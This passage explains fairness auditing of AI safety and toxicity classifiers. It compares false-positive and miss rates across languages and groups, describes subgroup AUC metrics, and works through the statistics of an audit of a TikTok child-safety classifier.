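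| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% | 15% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 43% | 50% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 23% | 72% | 57% | 40% |

Both systems seem to serve Hindi speakers best of all eleven groups when judged only by false positives, but they also have their highest miss rates for Hindi speakers. PolyGuard produces the most false positives for Arabic speakers, and its miss rate for them is the second highest. Changing the threshold wouldn't help much, because PolyGuard's AUC was 0.59 for Arabic and 0.54 for Hindi, compared with 0.87 for English. Both systems were built to judge requests to language models, so they may do better at that task.

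Other tests show uneven protection. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged fewer than 10% of requests for misinformation in Igbo, a Nigerian language, compared with 30% to 50% or more in many other languages. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that language models often protect well-represented racial and religious groups better than disabled people. It also warns against comparing raw refusal rates between groups, because some groups appear more often in toxic benchmark prompts and others in benign ones.

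### When an operator may use group membership

Equalising error rates usually takes a different threshold for each group, so the operator has to know each person's group. Ignoring group membership can also be unfair. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A court that ignored sex would detain some women who posed less risk than men it released. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. Removing group membership from a classifier's inputs may also achieve little, because other inputs often reveal it, as Hardt and colleagues point out.

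An operator might use group membership to correct a classifier's scores or to infer a user's intent. Correcting scores is much easier to defend. Sabadin and colleagues found that one toxicity classifier's typical score for harmless sentences ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. Setting a separate threshold for each language would correct for this fault. If the operator instead set a stricter threshold for Portuguese speakers because more of them had misused the product, it would treat all of them with suspicion because of a first language they can't easily change.

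Professional status differs from characteristics such as ethnicity because people choose their profession, it helps explain why they send a request, and an operator can verify it. Specialists can also apply for looser safeguards. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, language and national origin. It doesn't list profession, but it also covers any "other status", so the omission doesn't settle whether professions may be treated differently. Hinsch argues that no list of characteristics can settle whether different treatment is justified, because that depends on the purpose. Hellman argues that US law restricts the use of protected characteristics less than many designers assume.

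Verification can still disadvantage groups indirectly. Students, independent researchers and people in countries where documents are hard to check may do the same legitimate work as verified specialists but be unable to prove it. An operator should therefore also measure how often the standard filter blocks harmless, unverified specialists.

A model may also react to group membership when nobody intended it to. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examined over 24,000 responses from two open models, comparing those given to users who stated their identity with those given to users who only wrote in a dialect. For Black users, stating their identity led to more refusals.

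### Subgroup scores for toxic comments

Researchers who study online comments developed ways to compare groups without choosing a threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, wanted to detect classifiers that treat words such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. They compared comments that mention a group with all other comments, which they call the background, using three versions of AUC:

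- Subgroup AUC is the chance that a toxic comment mentioning the group scores higher than a harmless one mentioning it. A low value means the classifier separates the two poorly within the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a toxic background comment scores higher than a harmless comment mentioning the group. A low value predicts false alarms for the group under a shared threshold.
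- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a toxic comment mentioning the group scores higher than a harmless background comment. A low value predicts misses.

None of the three measures depends on prevalence. All can miss a small shift in a group's scores that doesn't put any pair of comments in the wrong order, so Borkan and colleagues added a fourth measure, the average equality gap. It directly compares the scores of toxic comments that mention the group with those of toxic background comments, and does the same for harmless comments.

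Surana used the three AUCs on the toxicity classifiers whose calibration differed between groups. With ordinary training, the overall AUC was 0.940, but for comments mentioning white people the BPSN AUC was 0.780 and the BNSP AUC was 0.948, which suggests false alarms rather than misses. Reweighting raised the BPSN AUC to 0.884 but lowered the BNSP AUC to 0.830, so it traded false alarms for misses. With separate thresholds for each identity, the excess error rate fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points for comments mentioning white people and rose from 9.3 to 11.2 for those mentioning Muslims.

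A low BPSN AUC doesn't prove bias on its own. The result of Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that calibrated but imperfect scores tend to be higher for harmless members of a high-prevalence group than for harmless members of a low-prevalence group.

### An audit of a video filter by language

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited MTikGuard, a published child-safety classifier for TikTok videos that combines video frames with text from speech and on-screen writing. They rebuilt it from the public videos and training code, ran it on 790 test clips and compared its errors across languages. The precision figures in this table are calculated from their published rates.

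| Language | Harmless clips wrongly flagged | Harmful clips missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 14 of 142 (9.9%) | 16 of 340 (4.7%) | 96% |
| English | 4 of 46 (8.7%) | 4 of 188 (2.1%) | 98% |
| Not detected | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 0 of 62 (0%) | 97% |

Subasi and Chudziak compared every pair of languages with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The largest gap in false positive rates was 8.0 percentage points, between English clips and clips with no detected language. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this extreme would occur 59% of the time (p = 0.59). The largest gap in miss rates was 4.7 points (p = 0.15). After correction for multiple comparisons, no p-value was below 0.44.

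The largest gap between several groups is a poor sign of unfairness, because chance alone produces a gap. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that the gap between the best and worst of ten languages averages 9.2 points when each has 100 cases and a true error rate of 10%. With the audit's three sample sizes and the same true rate, the average gap would be about nine points, larger than the gap Subasi and Chudziak found.

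The results also don't show that the classifier treats the languages equally, because the test had only an estimated 11% or so chance of detecting a gap like the observed one. For an 80% chance, the actual false positive rate for clips with no detected language would have to be 45% to 50%.

They did find a difference earlier in the process. The classifier reads at most 64 word pieces of text per clip, and Vietnamese needs more pieces than English for the same number of characters. It reads 57% of the text in the median Vietnamese clip and 76% in the median English clip (p = 0.042 after correction). They didn't retrain the classifier with a higher limit, so the effect on its decisions is unknown.

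The audit found no evidence that the equal error rates criterion was violated, but it had too little data to rule out a violation. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that detecting that one language's error rate is 10 points worse than the others' takes about 200 cases per language for each kind of error, and the audit had only 46 harmless English clips.

Precision is close to equal on the test clips, at 96% to 98%, but three quarters of those clips are harmful. If 5% of clips were harmful in each language, the same error rates would give a precision of 34% for Vietnamese, 37% for English and 24% for clips with no detected language.

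A supporter of a single risk threshold would need the audit to show whether clips with the same score are equally likely to be harmful in each language, which the error rates don't show. Even if the scores were calibrated, the text limit would still be a concern, because discarding more of the Vietnamese text could make the scores for those clips less informative.

Someone trying to minimise total harm would start with the Vietnamese clips, which account for 30 of the 40 errors. Raising the text limit is an easy change to try first, provided the operator then checks whether it reduces misses and false alarms.
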